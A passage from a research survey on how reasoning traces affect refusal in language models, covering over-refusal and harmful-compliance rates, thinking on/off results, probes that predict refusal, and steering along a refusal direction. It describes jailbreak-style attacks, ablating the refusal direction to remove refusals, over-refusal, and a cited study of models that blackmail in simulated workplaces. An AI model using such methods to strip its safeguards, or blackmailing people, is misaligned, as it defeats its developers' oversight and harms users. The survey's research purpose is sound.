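| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% | 44.9% | 10.4% | 7.9% |

Among the difficult prompts, the more harmful ones a model complied with, the fewer harmless ones it refused. GPT-OSS-20B complied with the fewest harmful prompts but refused almost half of the harmless ones, while Qwen3-8B answered nearly everything. None of the four models had low rates of both harmful compliance and over-refusal, so there was plenty of room for reasoning to improve both.

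The rates depend heavily on the prompts. Qwen3-8B complied with 30.1% of StrongREJECT's plain requests but 91.2% of the FORTRESS prompts. Among the three collections of harmless prompts, GPT-OSS-20B refused 58.1% of the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard but only 3.0% of those in CoCoNot. These figures are not estimates of how often the models refuse ordinary users.

#### What reasoning changed

Across the four models, reasoning left the majority outcome unchanged on 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the set of prompts. Where it did change the outcome, it led Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning to answer more of both the harmless and the harmful prompts, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both.

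One possible reason for the difference is that OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B to reason about written safety rules, so its traces may more often contain reasons for refusing. Ri and colleagues did not test this, and the models differ in many other ways.

Judging each prompt by its majority answer can hide changes in how often a model refuses. If a model refused a harmful prompt 17 times out of 32 without reasoning and all 32 times with it, the prompt would count as unchanged, although compliance had fallen from almost half of the answers to none. Ri and colleagues repeated the comparison with two more lenient measures. One counted any movement in the right direction, and the other averaged the change in refusal rates across prompts. The conclusion mostly held, although they describe Phi-4-Reasoning as a mild exception.

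#### Partial and extended traces

Ri and colleagues also varied the length of the reasoning. They cut traces off at a fraction of their natural length, such as 20% or 60%, and made the model answer from there. They also blocked the tag that closes the trace, which forced the model to reason past its natural stopping point. Most of the models tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless prompts as the trace approached its natural length. GPT-OSS-20B again became more cautious with both. Reasoning beyond the natural stopping point made little difference.

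That last result does not match the gains Jiang and colleagues got from forcing long traces. A cue to reconsider may explain the difference. Jiang and colleagues could insert a word like "Wait", whereas Ri and colleagues only stopped the model from closing its trace and let it choose another token. The type of request probably matters too. Jiang and colleagues' largest gains came on StrongREJECT's plain requests. Most of the R1 models gained little on WildJailbreak's disguised requests, which made up 80% of the harmful prompts in Ri and colleagues' study.

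The two studies agree more closely on the effect of switching reasoning off. It made all six distilled R1 models and three of the four models that Ri and colleagues tested safer on harmful prompts. It also made those three models refuse more harmless prompts. The distilled R1 models may have done the same, but this is a guess because they were not tested on harmless prompts.

The size of the effect also differs. On WildJailbreak, an empty trace raised the R1 models' share of safe responses by 32 to 48 points. In the later study, reasoning changed the majority outcome on at most 30% of prompts. Including the trace in the score inflated the earlier figures somewhat, and a vague answer can be safe without being a refusal. The models also come from different developers with different safety training, and reasoning may reduce safety more in models that had little safety training.

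Ri and colleagues could usually predict whether a model would refuse by looking at its internal state at the first token of the reasoning trace. They offer this as an explanation for why reasoning changed so few outcomes. Reasoning might have more influence on harder requests or in much larger models. Ri and colleagues note that they tested only open models of moderate size.

### Longer reasoning under attack

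OpenAI's experiments gave more favourable results for long reasoning. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer while attackers tried to make them misbehave. Longer reasoning reduced the attackers' success rate across a variety of attacks, in many cases towards zero, but there were important exceptions where it did not help.

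Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) replied with *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* They found a similar benefit in smaller open models, including R1, Qwen3 and Phi reasoning models. But they pointed out that the OpenAI experiments assumed attackers had no access to the reasoning trace. When attackers had access, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust.

The benefit in open models is hard to reconcile with Ri and colleagues' finding that more reasoning made Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-Reasoning comply with more harmful prompts. The kind of attack probably matters. Some attacks use instructions designed to divert the model from its task, and a model that reasons for longer has more chances to notice them. Others disguise a harmful request, so the model has to work out what the user wants and decide whether to help. A lower attack success rate also does not show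 whether the model refuses more harmless requests.

### When the harm has to be inferred

Reasoning should help most when no single part of the prompt reveals its harmful purpose, because a model that reasons could work out the purpose and then decline. A model that refuses only openly dangerous requests would miss it. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 15 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some were ordinary chat models.

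The researchers took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. In one condition, the prompt stated the request outright. In the others, the model had to infer it from scattered information, sometimes within a much longer unrelated text. A judge model scored each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5, which meant the response fulfilled the harmful purpose, counted as unsafe. This standard is lenient because it counts partial help as safe.

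When the prompt stated the request, the models responded safely 100% of the time on average without the long text and 95% of the time with 64,000 tokens of it. When they had to infer the request, these averages fell to 55% and 42%. The models varied widely. With the longest texts, GPT-5.2 responded safely to about 78% of the inferred requests and Gemini 3 Flash to about 6%. Newer models exist, and these rates may not apply to them.

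A model could fail this test because it recognised the purpose of a request and complied anyway, or because it saw no harm in what it had pieced together. It could also score well by failing to piece the request together, since it would then have nothing harmful to carry out. To check whether models could piece requests together, Fu and colleagues built harmless ones in the same way. GPT-OSS-20B worked out the purpose of 95% to 100% of these scattered harmless requests. In the most demanding version with the longest texts, it worked out the purpose of every harmless request but responded safely to only 40% of the harmful ones. The model could evidently infer a request's purpose but did not reliably refuse when that purpose was harmful.

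#### More effort, fewer failures

OpenAI's GPT-OSS models have a setting for how much effort they put into reasoning. Fu and colleagues used it to vary the reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B, the larger model in the family, on the inferred requests:

| Reasoning effort | Safe responses, no added text | Safe responses, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 72% | 12% |
| Medium | 91% | 40% |
| High | 92% | 63% |

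With no added text, nearly all of the improvement came between low and medium effort. High effort helped further when the added text was long, but more than a third of those responses were still unsafe.

The traces of GPT-OSS-20B suggest why. Fu and colleagues gave the model prompts with 16,000 tokens of text and sorted 900 of its responses at each effort level by whether and how they failed. At low effort, the traces averaged 311 characters and 7% of the responses were safe. In 72.7%, the model put the pieces together without recognising that the result was harmful. At high effort, the traces averaged 3,884 characters, 76% of the responses were safe, and the share with this failure fell to 13.0%. The share in which the model gave a warning but still complied also fell, from 20.3% to 10.0%.

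In these two models, longer reasoning went along with better recognition of harm. Fu and colleagues note that they cannot tell from the traces alone whether better recognition caused the rise in safe responses. General caution may also have contributed, since in experiments by Ri and colleagues, reasoning made GPT-OSS-20B refuse more harmless prompts too. Over-refusal rates at each effort level would help separate the two explanations.

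The effect of reasoning may depend more on the model than on the type of request. Many disguised requests also require a model to infer the user's purpose, yet reasoning made Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Think more likely to comply with them. Fu and colleagues varied reasoning effort only in the GPT-OSS family, which OpenAI trained to reason about safety, so their results do not show that longer reasoning would help other models recognise harm that they have to infer.

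### Claude models with thinking on and off

Outside researchers can rarely remove a commercial model's reasoning trace and compare the results on a large scale, but a few companies publish the comparison themselves. Anthropic lets users of some Claude models switch between a default mode, in which the model answers quickly, and "extended thinking", in which it reasons first. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 gives results for four models in both modes. Anthropic tested them in six languages, using harmful prompts that clearly violated its usage policy and harmless prompts on sensitive subjects.

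| Model | Harmless responses to harmful prompts, default | With extended thinking | Over-refusal, default | With extended thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.70% | 99.85% | 0.18% | 0.27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.22% | 99.40% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.32% | 99.42% | 0.05% | 0.04% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 98.86% | 99.42% | 0.17% | 0.08% |

Extended thinking reduced harmful responses in all four models. The reductions were small in percentage points but large relative to the number of harmful responses. Sonnet 4.5 gave harmful responses to 1.68% of harmful prompts by default and 0.58% with extended thinking, a drop of about two thirds. The rate fell by about half in both Opus models.

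Three of the models also refused slightly fewer harmless prompts with extended thinking, but the change is smaller than the margin of error for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, and barely larger than it for Opus 4.1. There is good evidence that thinking made these models safer on clearly harmful prompts, and no sign that it made them refuse more harmless ones. None of the open models in the study by Ri and colleagues showed both results.

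Opus 4.5 showed a trade-off, as its over-refusal rate rose from 0.18% to 0.27% with thinking on. Anthropic describes this as a reversal of the trend in its other recent models. Most of the additional refusals were on questions about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking, where thinking sometimes made the model too cautious.

The prompts explain part of the contrast with the open models. Anthropic used straightforward violations and says its tests are close to saturation, meaning the models get nearly everything right. Ri and colleagues avoided such prompts. A model can reason well about an obvious violation and still be misled by a disguised one. Anthropic's safety training probably also plays a part, but the card does not measure its effect separately.

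#### Newer models

The same comparison is not available for Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026. Users cannot switch its thinking off, so Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports its results only with thinking on. For models that offer both modes, the card combines the results from both into one figure. It separates results by whether the model has a system prompt, the instructions that a company places before the user's message. The first figure in each pair is for the model without a system prompt, and the second is for the Claude.ai website, which uses one.

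| Model | Harmless responses to harmful prompts | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% / 99.53% | 0% / 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% / 98.54% | 0.09% / 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% / 99.20% | 0.59% / 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% / 99.54% | 0.01% / 0.59% |

These rates can't be compared with the 2025 figures because Anthropic has since changed its tests and added a seventh language. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 did slightly worse on harmful prompts than the other three models, even though it always reasons first. Anthropic attributes most of its gap with Opus 5 to questions about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then add practical details meant to reduce harm. For example, it would decline to name a dose but describe how to make an injection safer. Anthropic graded strictly and counted many such answers as failures,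 including ones that discouraged drug use.

On Claude.ai, written instructions led all four models to give fewer harmful responses and refuse more harmless prompts. Fable 5.1's harmful response rate fell from 5.33% to 0.47%, while its refusal rate on harmless prompts rose by about a third of a percentage point. Reasoning had the same effect on GPT-OSS-20B, but it increased refusals of harmless prompts much more.

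## When the decision to refuse is made

Switching a model's reasoning on and off shows whether the reasoning trace changes the outcome, but not when the outcome becomes fixed. That could happen before the trace begins, during it, or in the step from trace to answer. Two studies on this question seem to contradict each other. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that what a model writes in its trace affects whether it refuses. Ri and colleagues found that the outcome is largely predictable before the model writes any visible reasoning and rarely changes afterwards. Both studies tested Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, so the choice of models cannot fully explain the difference in findings.

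### Several traces from one prompt

A model picks its tokens partly at random, so the same prompt produces a different trace each time. If the outcome were fixed before the trace, every trace would lead to the same result, but if it depends on the trace, some traces should lead to refusal and others to compliance. In that case, answers generated from the same trace should also mostly agree.

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested this on the distilled R1 models based on Llama (8B) and Qwen (7B), and on Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They used 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts, and added 500 borderline ones for this experiment because some models, particularly GPT-OSS-20B, refused so much of the original set. For each prompt, a model wrote five traces and five answers after each trace. GPT-OSS-20B scored the 25 answers with the StrongREJECT rubric, from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance), without seeing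 the traces. It therefore also graded its own answers.

The researchers measured how much the scores varied using the standard deviation, which is 0 when all the scores are the same and 0.5 when half are 0 and half are 1. In their example, a prompt has two traces, and every answer scores 0 after one trace and 1 after the other. The standard deviation is 0.5 across all the answers but 0 within each trace, so the choice of trace accounts for all of the variation. If both traces led to a mixture of refusals and compliance, the standard deviation within each trace would stay close to 0.5, and the outcome would depend on chance at the final step.

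The table gives the averages across all prompts.

| Model | Average score | Standard deviation, same prompt | Standard deviation, same prompt and trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 distilled into Llama, 8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1 distilled into Qwen, 7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Once GPT-OSS-20B has written its reasoning trace, its answers hardly vary. In the two distilled R1 models, about half of the variation in answers remains at that point. Some of that remainder may come from answers that all comply but differ in how much they help.

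Part of each drop is a statistical artefact. A sample of five answers tends to show less variation than a sample of 25 from the same source, because a rare outcome often doesn't appear among five. If a prompt led to full compliance one time in ten, whatever the trace, the standard deviation would average about 0.28 for 25 answers and 0.19 for five. That is a drop of a third, even though the trace has no effect. With very rare outcomes, the drop can exceed half. The averages for the first three models are therefore weak evidence by themselves that the trace has an effect, but GPT-OSS-20B's drop of 93% is too large to result from the smaller sample alone.

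Individual prompts provide better evidence. Each model had some prompts for which the standard deviation fell from about 0.5 to about 0. For one request about identity theft, three of the distilled Llama model's traces led only to refusals and two led only to full compliance. If each answer were an independent coin flip, all five traces would each produce five matching answers for only about one prompt in a million, so for prompts like these the trace must determine whether the model refuses.

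Such prompts are a minority. GPT-OSS-20B's average standard deviation was 0.045. An evenly split prompt has a standard deviation of 0.5, so at most 9% of the prompts could be evenly split. The same calculation gives an upper limit of 42% for the distilled Llama model.

### Which sentence settles the outcome

Yamaguchi and colleagues adapted a method from research on mathematical reasoning to find where in the trace the outcome settles. They gave a model the prompt and the first sentence of one of its earlier traces, then had it write the rest of the trace and an answer ten times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, then the first three, and so on. When the ten answers stop varying, the sentences supplied so far have settled the outcome.

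The method needs many fresh continuations because a single trace shows only one of the paths a model might have taken. *Thought Branches* (2025) uses a similar approach to study models that appear to blackmail people in simulated workplaces. Sentences about self-preservation in the models' traces had little effect on what the models went on to do, although a reader might take those sentences for the motive.

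Yamaguchi and colleagues applied the method only to prompts for which the trace clearly decided the outcome. The standard deviation had to be at least 0.43 across all of a prompt's answers and no more than 0.03 on average within a trace. They randomly drew 32 qualifying prompts for the distilled Llama model and 32 for GPT-OSS-20B.

In the distilled Llama model, the variation fell sharply near the start of the trace, often after a single sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, it fell gradually as the trace went on. The outcome could therefore remain undecided for much of GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning, at least on these prompts.

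The researchers then took several opening sentences that the distilled model had written for the same request and had it complete each one 15 times. Two openings that meant almost the same thing produced average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00. The distilled Qwen model, given the same two openings, scored 1.00 and 0.13. Both models learned from R1's traces, so they may have inherited the same associations between certain openings and certain outcomes. The researchers did not test whether R1 has these associations.

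Because the researchers supplied the opening sentences themselves, the result is evidence that the opening causes the difference in what follows. The effect is hard to describe as deliberation, since neither opening contains an argument that the other lacks. It resembles the shallow refusal that Qi and colleagues found in chat models, where the first words of the answer largely determine the rest, except that in this distilled model the first words of the trace can have that effect.

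*SafeKey* (2025) reports a similar pattern from reading traces by hand. The distilled Llama model always began by restating the request. In 86.7% of its responses, a sentence soon afterwards indicated whether the whole response would be safe. In some exceptions, the model raised safety concerns early but still answered the request.

Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation may explain why the two models differ. A distilled model learns to imitate finished reasoning traces, so it may reproduce the form of careful reasoning without its function. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B with reinforcement learning and also trained it to reason about safety rules. GPT-OSS-20B is also more than twice as large as the distilled model. Because the experiment compares only these two models, it cannot show which difference matters.

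### Predicting the outcome from the first token

Ri and colleagues first recorded the model's internal state, the list of numbers it computes at each token, from the final layer at the first token of the trace. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from that state whether the final answer would be a refusal. The data covered 2,500 harmful and 6,750 harmless prompts, with one response to each. They tested the probe only on prompts left out of its training.

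They report the probe's accuracy as an AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen response that ended in refusal a higher score than a randomly chosen one that ended in compliance. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Across Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.84 to 0.95, and from 0.90 to 0.97 when harmful and harmless prompts were pooled.

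The useful information was in the internal state, with almost none in the text of the first token. A classifier given only the token's text had a pooled AUROC of 0.50 to 0.52 for three of the models and 0.60 for GPT-OSS-20B. When the researchers trained further probes at 20 positions in the input, predictions were weak through most of the prompt and improved sharply near its end. In five more models, including the distilled Llama model, the internal states at the start of the trace also separated refusals from compliance.

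A probe can predict a decision the model has not yet made. The prompts came from several collections with very different refusal rates, so a probe could score well partly by recognising the type of prompt. The text-only classifier does not rule this out, because its input included the first token of the trace but not the prompt.

#### Why the word predicts nothing but still matters

In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) help explain why the token's text is so uninformative. They sampled many responses by the distilled Llama and Qwen models to harmful requests. The great majority of traces opened with a word such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model later refused, so the opening word does not distinguish refusals from compliance.

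The way a model's output begins can affect whether it refuses. When Yang and colleagues replaced the usual opening with a single safety-related token, harmful compliance on StrongREJECT fell from 37.4% to 4.5% for the distilled Llama model and from 49.2% to 20.1% for the distilled Qwen model. The models also became more likely to refuse harmless requests. With a full eight-token safety phrase, the Llama model's over-refusal rate on XSTest rose from 5.2% to 22.4%.

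The early outcome is therefore a tendency that different text can override. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for tool use. Before a reasoning model had written any reasoning, a probe could often predict whether it would call an external tool. Changing the model's internal state reversed the choice in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and test, and the model often went on to justify the new choice in its reasoning.

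### Answers from an unfinished trace

An early prediction could still be wrong if the model changed course later. To study this, Ri and colleagues collected eight traces for each prompt and cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. From every cut, the model wrote eight final answers without any further reasoning. If q is the share of those answers that refuse, their measure is:

continuation variance = average of 4q(1 − q)

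If all eight answers refuse, or all eight comply, the value is 0. If six refuse and two comply, q is 0.75 and the value is 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.75. An even split gives the maximum of 1.

The researchers calculated that if each answer were a fair coin flip, the average would be 1 − 1/n for n flips, or 0.875 for eight. It would be below 1 because eight flips often don't split four and four. The observed values were below 0.2 in all four models after a fifth of the trace, and fell further as the trace got longer. Ri and colleagues conclude that later reasoning mostly completes a course set early on.

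Some cases can remain unsettled even when the average is below 0.2. For example, the average would be about 0.2 if 23% of the cut traces led to coin flips and each of the others always led to one outcome. Comparing the average with a coin flip also overstates how much the trace settles, because many prompts draw the same response every time and would have a continuation variance close to 0 even without a trace.

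The measure also supports only part of what the researchers conclude from it. Suppose a model always complies when it has to answer after 20% of its trace, but always refuses after the whole trace. The continuation variance would be 0 at both points, even though the remaining reasoning reversed the outcome. Low variance shows only that the model answers consistently from a cut trace, and the rest of the trace could still change the answer. Yamaguchi and colleagues avoided this problem by letting the model write the rest of its reasoning before it answered.

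Ri and colleagues also found that turning reasoning on seldom changed a prompt's majority outcome, so complete reversals cannot be common. But most of the models complied somewhat more often with longer traces, which means some outcomes change after the first fifth of the trace.

### Apparent changes of mind

Reasoning traces often read like deliberation about whether to answer a request. A model may write that a question is dangerous, then that the user could be a researcher, then that it should decline. Ri and colleagues tested whether these reversals affect the answer.

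The researchers collected four reasoning traces for each of 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance, or neutral. Wherever a trace switched from one leaning to the other, the researchers cut it just before the switch and again where the new leaning ended. They had the model write 100 final answers from each cut and compared the two refusal rates.

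Between 15% and 34% of traces contained at least one switch, depending on the model. Of these switches, 71% to 92% had no statistically significant effect on the answers. About three quarters happened when at least 95% of the answers already agreed. When a switch did have a significant effect, it moved the answers in the direction a reader would expect 87% to 98% of the time.

The models differed in how often they switched and how much it mattered:

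| Model | Switches per trace | Switches per trace with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.20 | 0.10 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1.43 | 0.19 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.32 | 0.09 |

At most 34% of traces contained any switch, so averages above 1 mean some traces switched back and forth several times. Qwen3-8B switched much more often than GPT-OSS-20B, but only about one in twelve of its switches mattered, compared with more than a quarter of GPT-OSS-20B's. This fits the finding by Yamaguchi and colleagues that outcomes settle more gradually in GPT-OSS-20B.

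The share of switches without an effect may be too high. In a check of the labels, all three labelling models agreed on only 64.4% of sentences, although a majority vote failed on 1.3%. One wrong label in the middle of a consistent passage creates two false switches, neither of which would affect the answer. Comparing 100 answers with 100 others also misses small effects, because when the answers are evenly split, a standard test would not detect a shift of less than about 14 percentage points. Since the model answered immediately after each cut, the comparison also could not detect a sentence that mattered only because of the reasoning it led to.

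Still, these problems probably don't explain most of the ineffective switches, since so many occurred when nearly all the answers already agreed. A trace that includes reasons both to comply and to refuse is poor evidence that the model could have done either.

### How both findings can be true

A language model's internal state at a given token depends only on the text up to that token. At the first token of the reasoning trace, that text is the prompt, some fixed formatting and one word, which is usually the same across traces. Suppose a model refuses a request after one trace and complies after another, and both traces open with "Okay". The model's state at that token is the same both times, so a probe that predicts refusal from that state must make the same prediction for both traces and will be wrong about one of them.

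The first-token probe can therefore distinguish between prompts, but hardly ever between traces for the same prompt. Yamaguchi and colleagues measured the differences between traces that the probe cannot detect. The probe can have a high AUROC even if the trace determines whether the model refuses, as long as most prompts are not close cases.

In an invented example, a model always refuses 35 of 100 prompts and always complies with another 35, while its response to each of the other 30 depends on the reasoning trace, with half of the traces leading to refusal. A probe that knew each prompt's refusal rate perfectly, but nothing about the trace, would have an AUROC of 0.955 and be right about 85% of the time. Ri and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.95, and an accuracy of 76% to 88% when refusals and compliance count equally. Their results would therefore be possible even if the outcome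 depended on the trace for almost a third of prompts. They do not show that it does, because a probe that estimated refusal rates less accurately would produce the same figures with fewer such prompts.

The choice of prompts explains much of the remaining difference. The sentence-by-sentence experiment used only prompts for which different traces led to opposite outcomes. Ri and colleagues averaged over all their prompts, including many that got the same response every time. When Yamaguchi and colleagues averaged over all their prompts, they also found little variation, especially in GPT-OSS-20B.

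There is no good estimate of how common close cases are in ordinary use. *The Instability of Safety* gives a rough indication for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model. Across 20 sampling configurations, the model's decision changed at least once on 32% of 876 harmful prompts, but was substantially unstable on only 14.3%. A chat model writes no trace, so this variation arises in the answer itself. These shares could be higher or lower in a reasoning model, and they depend on how many borderline prompts a test contains.

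The two studies also agree more about the distilled Llama model than their conclusions suggest. In many of the close cases, the first sentence of its trace, well within the first fifth of a typical trace, settled the outcome. The evidence for a later decision comes mainly from GPT-OSS-20B. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found that refusal in the distilled Llama model depends on both its internal state and the text of its trace, which is further evidence that both studies are at least partly right.

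*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports a similar division in traces from other reasoning tasks. After a certain point, further steps seem to have no causal influence on the answer. Before that point, many traces go through one or more different guesses. For refusal, the point seems to come early for most prompts, and for some prompts, whether the model refuses may already be settled when the trace begins.

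#### Whether an early decision is a problem

Ri and colleagues describe much of the reasoning as rationalisation after the fact, but deciding early can be reasonable. If a request is plainly harmful, a model does not need to deliberate, so a reasoning trace that matches its initial tendency is not a sign of failure. The researchers accept this for unambiguous prompts.

Most of their prompts were not of that kind, and the models made many mistakes on them that better reasoning could have corrected. The models' failure to correct these mistakes is stronger evidence of poor deliberation than the early prediction, because a model that deliberated well would sometimes overturn its first tendency.

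### Predicting the answer from part of the trace

If the trace settles some cases, predictions should improve as more of it becomes available. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, tested this on the s1.1 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and the two distilled R1 models that Yamaguchi's team later used. None of these models had further safety training after they learned to reason. The researchers cut traces after each sentence, had the model answer from there, and trained a probe on the model's internal state at that point.

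Chan and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of safe answers that the probe identified with the share of its "safe" predictions that were correct. The maximum is 100. For the 7B version of s1.1, the score for predicting the final answer rose steadily from about 50 with none of the trace to between 75 and 80 with all of it. They estimate that reliable prediction takes about half the trace.

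Predicting far ahead was harder. When the probe forecast the answer 50 sentences later, it scored 35 to 40 after seeing at most five sentences and 50 to 60 after seeing 30 or 40. Probes trained on the answer that came immediately after each cut predicted that later answer better than probes trained to look ahead. Chan and colleagues take this as a sign that the early part of the trace may largely settle the outcome, with later sentences mostly elaborating on it.

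The studies use different measures and models, which may explain why the steady rise seems to conflict with Ri and colleagues' strong first-token predictions. In the experiment by Yamaguchi and colleagues, the two distilled R1 models gave much more varied responses to the same prompt than Qwen3-8B or GPT-OSS-20B. Outcomes are harder to predict from the prompt alone when they vary more between traces.

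Reading the internal state with the probe worked better than reading the trace. On StrongREJECT, the probe scored 69.1 for the 7B model, while GPT-4.1-nano scored 52.1 using the text. Seven computer science graduate students also did worse than the probe. Those who had studied 100 labelled examples did worse than those who had seen none, apparently because they picked up on irrelevant features such as trace length. The comparison with people used only 60 examples, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but the probe also beat the automatic text classifiers on much larger sets.

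#### Following the trace token by token

*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) applied probes throughout the reasoning traces of seven models: the distilled Llama model, four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and two Gemma 4 models from Google. The probes predicted whether the final answer would be harmful, which is slightly different from whether it would be a refusal. These predictions improved gradually as the probes were given more of the trace, while predictions of mistakes in mathematics were almost as good after 5% of the trace as after all of it.

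This contrast is the opposite of what one might expect if models worked out mathematical answers gradually but decided on safety at once. It depends partly on how progress is measured. By token count, predictions of harm stopped improving after about 1,000 tokens, while predictions of mathematical errors were still improving at 4,000. The mathematical traces varied sixfold in length, so the same number of tokens can cover very different shares of two traces. Most of the information useful for predicting harm seems to appear within the first thousand tokens, though not all of it in the first token.

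In this study, probes that read only a single token had an average AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.925 for probes that combined information from every token so far. The single-token score changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The training data accounts for much of the gap between these results and those of Ri and colleagues. Most of the single-token probes were trained on existing collections of prompts and responses. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained them on each model's own traces and outcomes instead, the average AUROC rose to about 0.86. Ri and colleagues also trained on the models' own outcomes, and always read the state at the same position, where nearly every trace has the same word. In the middle of a trace, neighbouring tokens can be as different as a comma and the name of a chemical, and the state reflects those differences as well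 as the likely outcome.

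## How refusal is represented inside the model while it reasons

Probes can predict from a model's internal state whether it will refuse, but accurate prediction does not prove that the model uses the information the probe reads. Researchers can test this by altering the internal state and checking whether the answer changes. In chat models, altering it along a single direction could switch refusal on or off. Reasoning models are harder to control this way because the text of the reasoning trace also affects whether they refuse.

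### The refusal direction in chat models

At each token, a layer's activations are several thousand numbers that define a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a direction in this space that controls refusal. They subtracted the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. If each token had only two activations, the averages might be (5, 1) for harmful requests and (2, 1) for harmless ones. The refusal direction would then be the difference of means, (3, 0), and only the first number would matter.

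Without any intervention, the chat models refused nearly all of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a standard test set. Removing the refusal direction from the models' activations largely eliminated their ability to refuse, while adding it made them refuse harmless requests.

Later work found other refusal directions besides this one. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) reports different directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety and for lack of ability. Steering a model with any of them produced much the same trade-off, in which fewer harmful answers came with more refusals of harmless requests. Wang and Miehling (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, found that one dimension is enough to control safety refusals, and that several distinct directions work about equally well.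 Five dimensions were not enough to control refusals in general contexts.

Yamaguchi and colleagues, including Arditi, repeated the experiment on their four reasoning models. Removing the refusal direction increased harmful compliance in all four, but less reliably than in chat models. It also typically lowered scores on ordinary reasoning tests by 5% to 30% of their original value, whereas chat models had lost almost none of their general ability. In these reasoning models, the direction seems to serve other functions besides refusal.

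The intervention also changed the models' reasoning traces. In one example, GPT-OSS-20B normally wrote that a policy disallowed the request, then refused. With the direction removed, it wrote that the user might be a scientist, then complied. The altered activations could have caused the compliance directly or by changing the trace.

### Pushing against refusal with and without a trace

Yang, Meier and colleagues separated these two possibilities in *Beyond a Single Direction*. They gave the 8B distilled Llama model 100 harmful requests, all of which it refused. They then used a direction computed from other requests to push the model's activations away from refusal, and varied how they treated the reasoning trace.

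| Trace | Push against refusal | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0% |
| Original | Yes | 39% |
| None | Yes | 70% |
| Rewritten under the push | Yes | 94% |
| Rewritten under the push | No | 48% |

The push was much less effective with the original trace present than with no trace. Yang, Meier and colleagues conclude that the original trace reinforces refusal. The model processes its trace again as it writes the answer, and reasons for refusing in that trace can partly restore the signal that the push weakens.

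The last row is the most direct evidence that the text matters. The model wrote these answers with unaltered activations, yet it complied with 48 requests it had refused after its original traces. The researchers noticed that the original traces stressed ethical objections and the rewritten ones left them out, but they did not check whether this difference held across all the traces or whether it caused the compliance.

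Changing both the text and the activations also reversed some refusals that neither change reversed alone. The push reversed at most 39 refusals with the original trace, and the rewritten trace reversed 48 without the push, for a total of at most 87. With both changes, the model complied with 94 requests, so at least seven of those refusals required both.

The experiment lacks a condition with neither a trace nor a push, so removing the trace could in principle explain the 70%. This is unlikely, because the same model responded safely to almost every plain request when Jiang and colleagues gave it an empty trace.

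The 0% baseline means the model refused all 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, but *First Token Matters*, by a different team (Yang, Yu and colleagues), reports that the same model complied with 45% of them. Differences in prompting, token choice or labelling may explain the discrepancy. The guard model that Yang, Meier and colleagues tested as a judge matched human labels on only 86% of 50 responses. The gap between 39% and 94% is too large to be a labelling problem, but the exact rates may not hold in other set-ups, and nobody has repeated the experiment on other reasoning models.

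Yang, Yu and colleagues also steered two distilled models, using refusal directions they computed from chat models in the same families. Steering against refusal raised harmful compliance from 45% to 75% in the Llama model and from 59% to 87% in the Qwen model. Steering towards refusal lowered it to 21% in Llama and 27% in Qwen. The distilled models have no documented safety training, so a direction that works in both the chat and distilled models may come partly from the base models they share.

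In a small experiment in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), the text of the trace also affected whether GPT-OSS-20B refused. When the trace began by arguing that a harmless request was harmful, the model refused in all seven cases. Arguing that a request was harmless reversed six of ten refusals. The model's activations also moved along the refusal direction, but they moved just as far along about one in five randomly drawn directions, so this is weak evidence that the text acted through the refusal direction.

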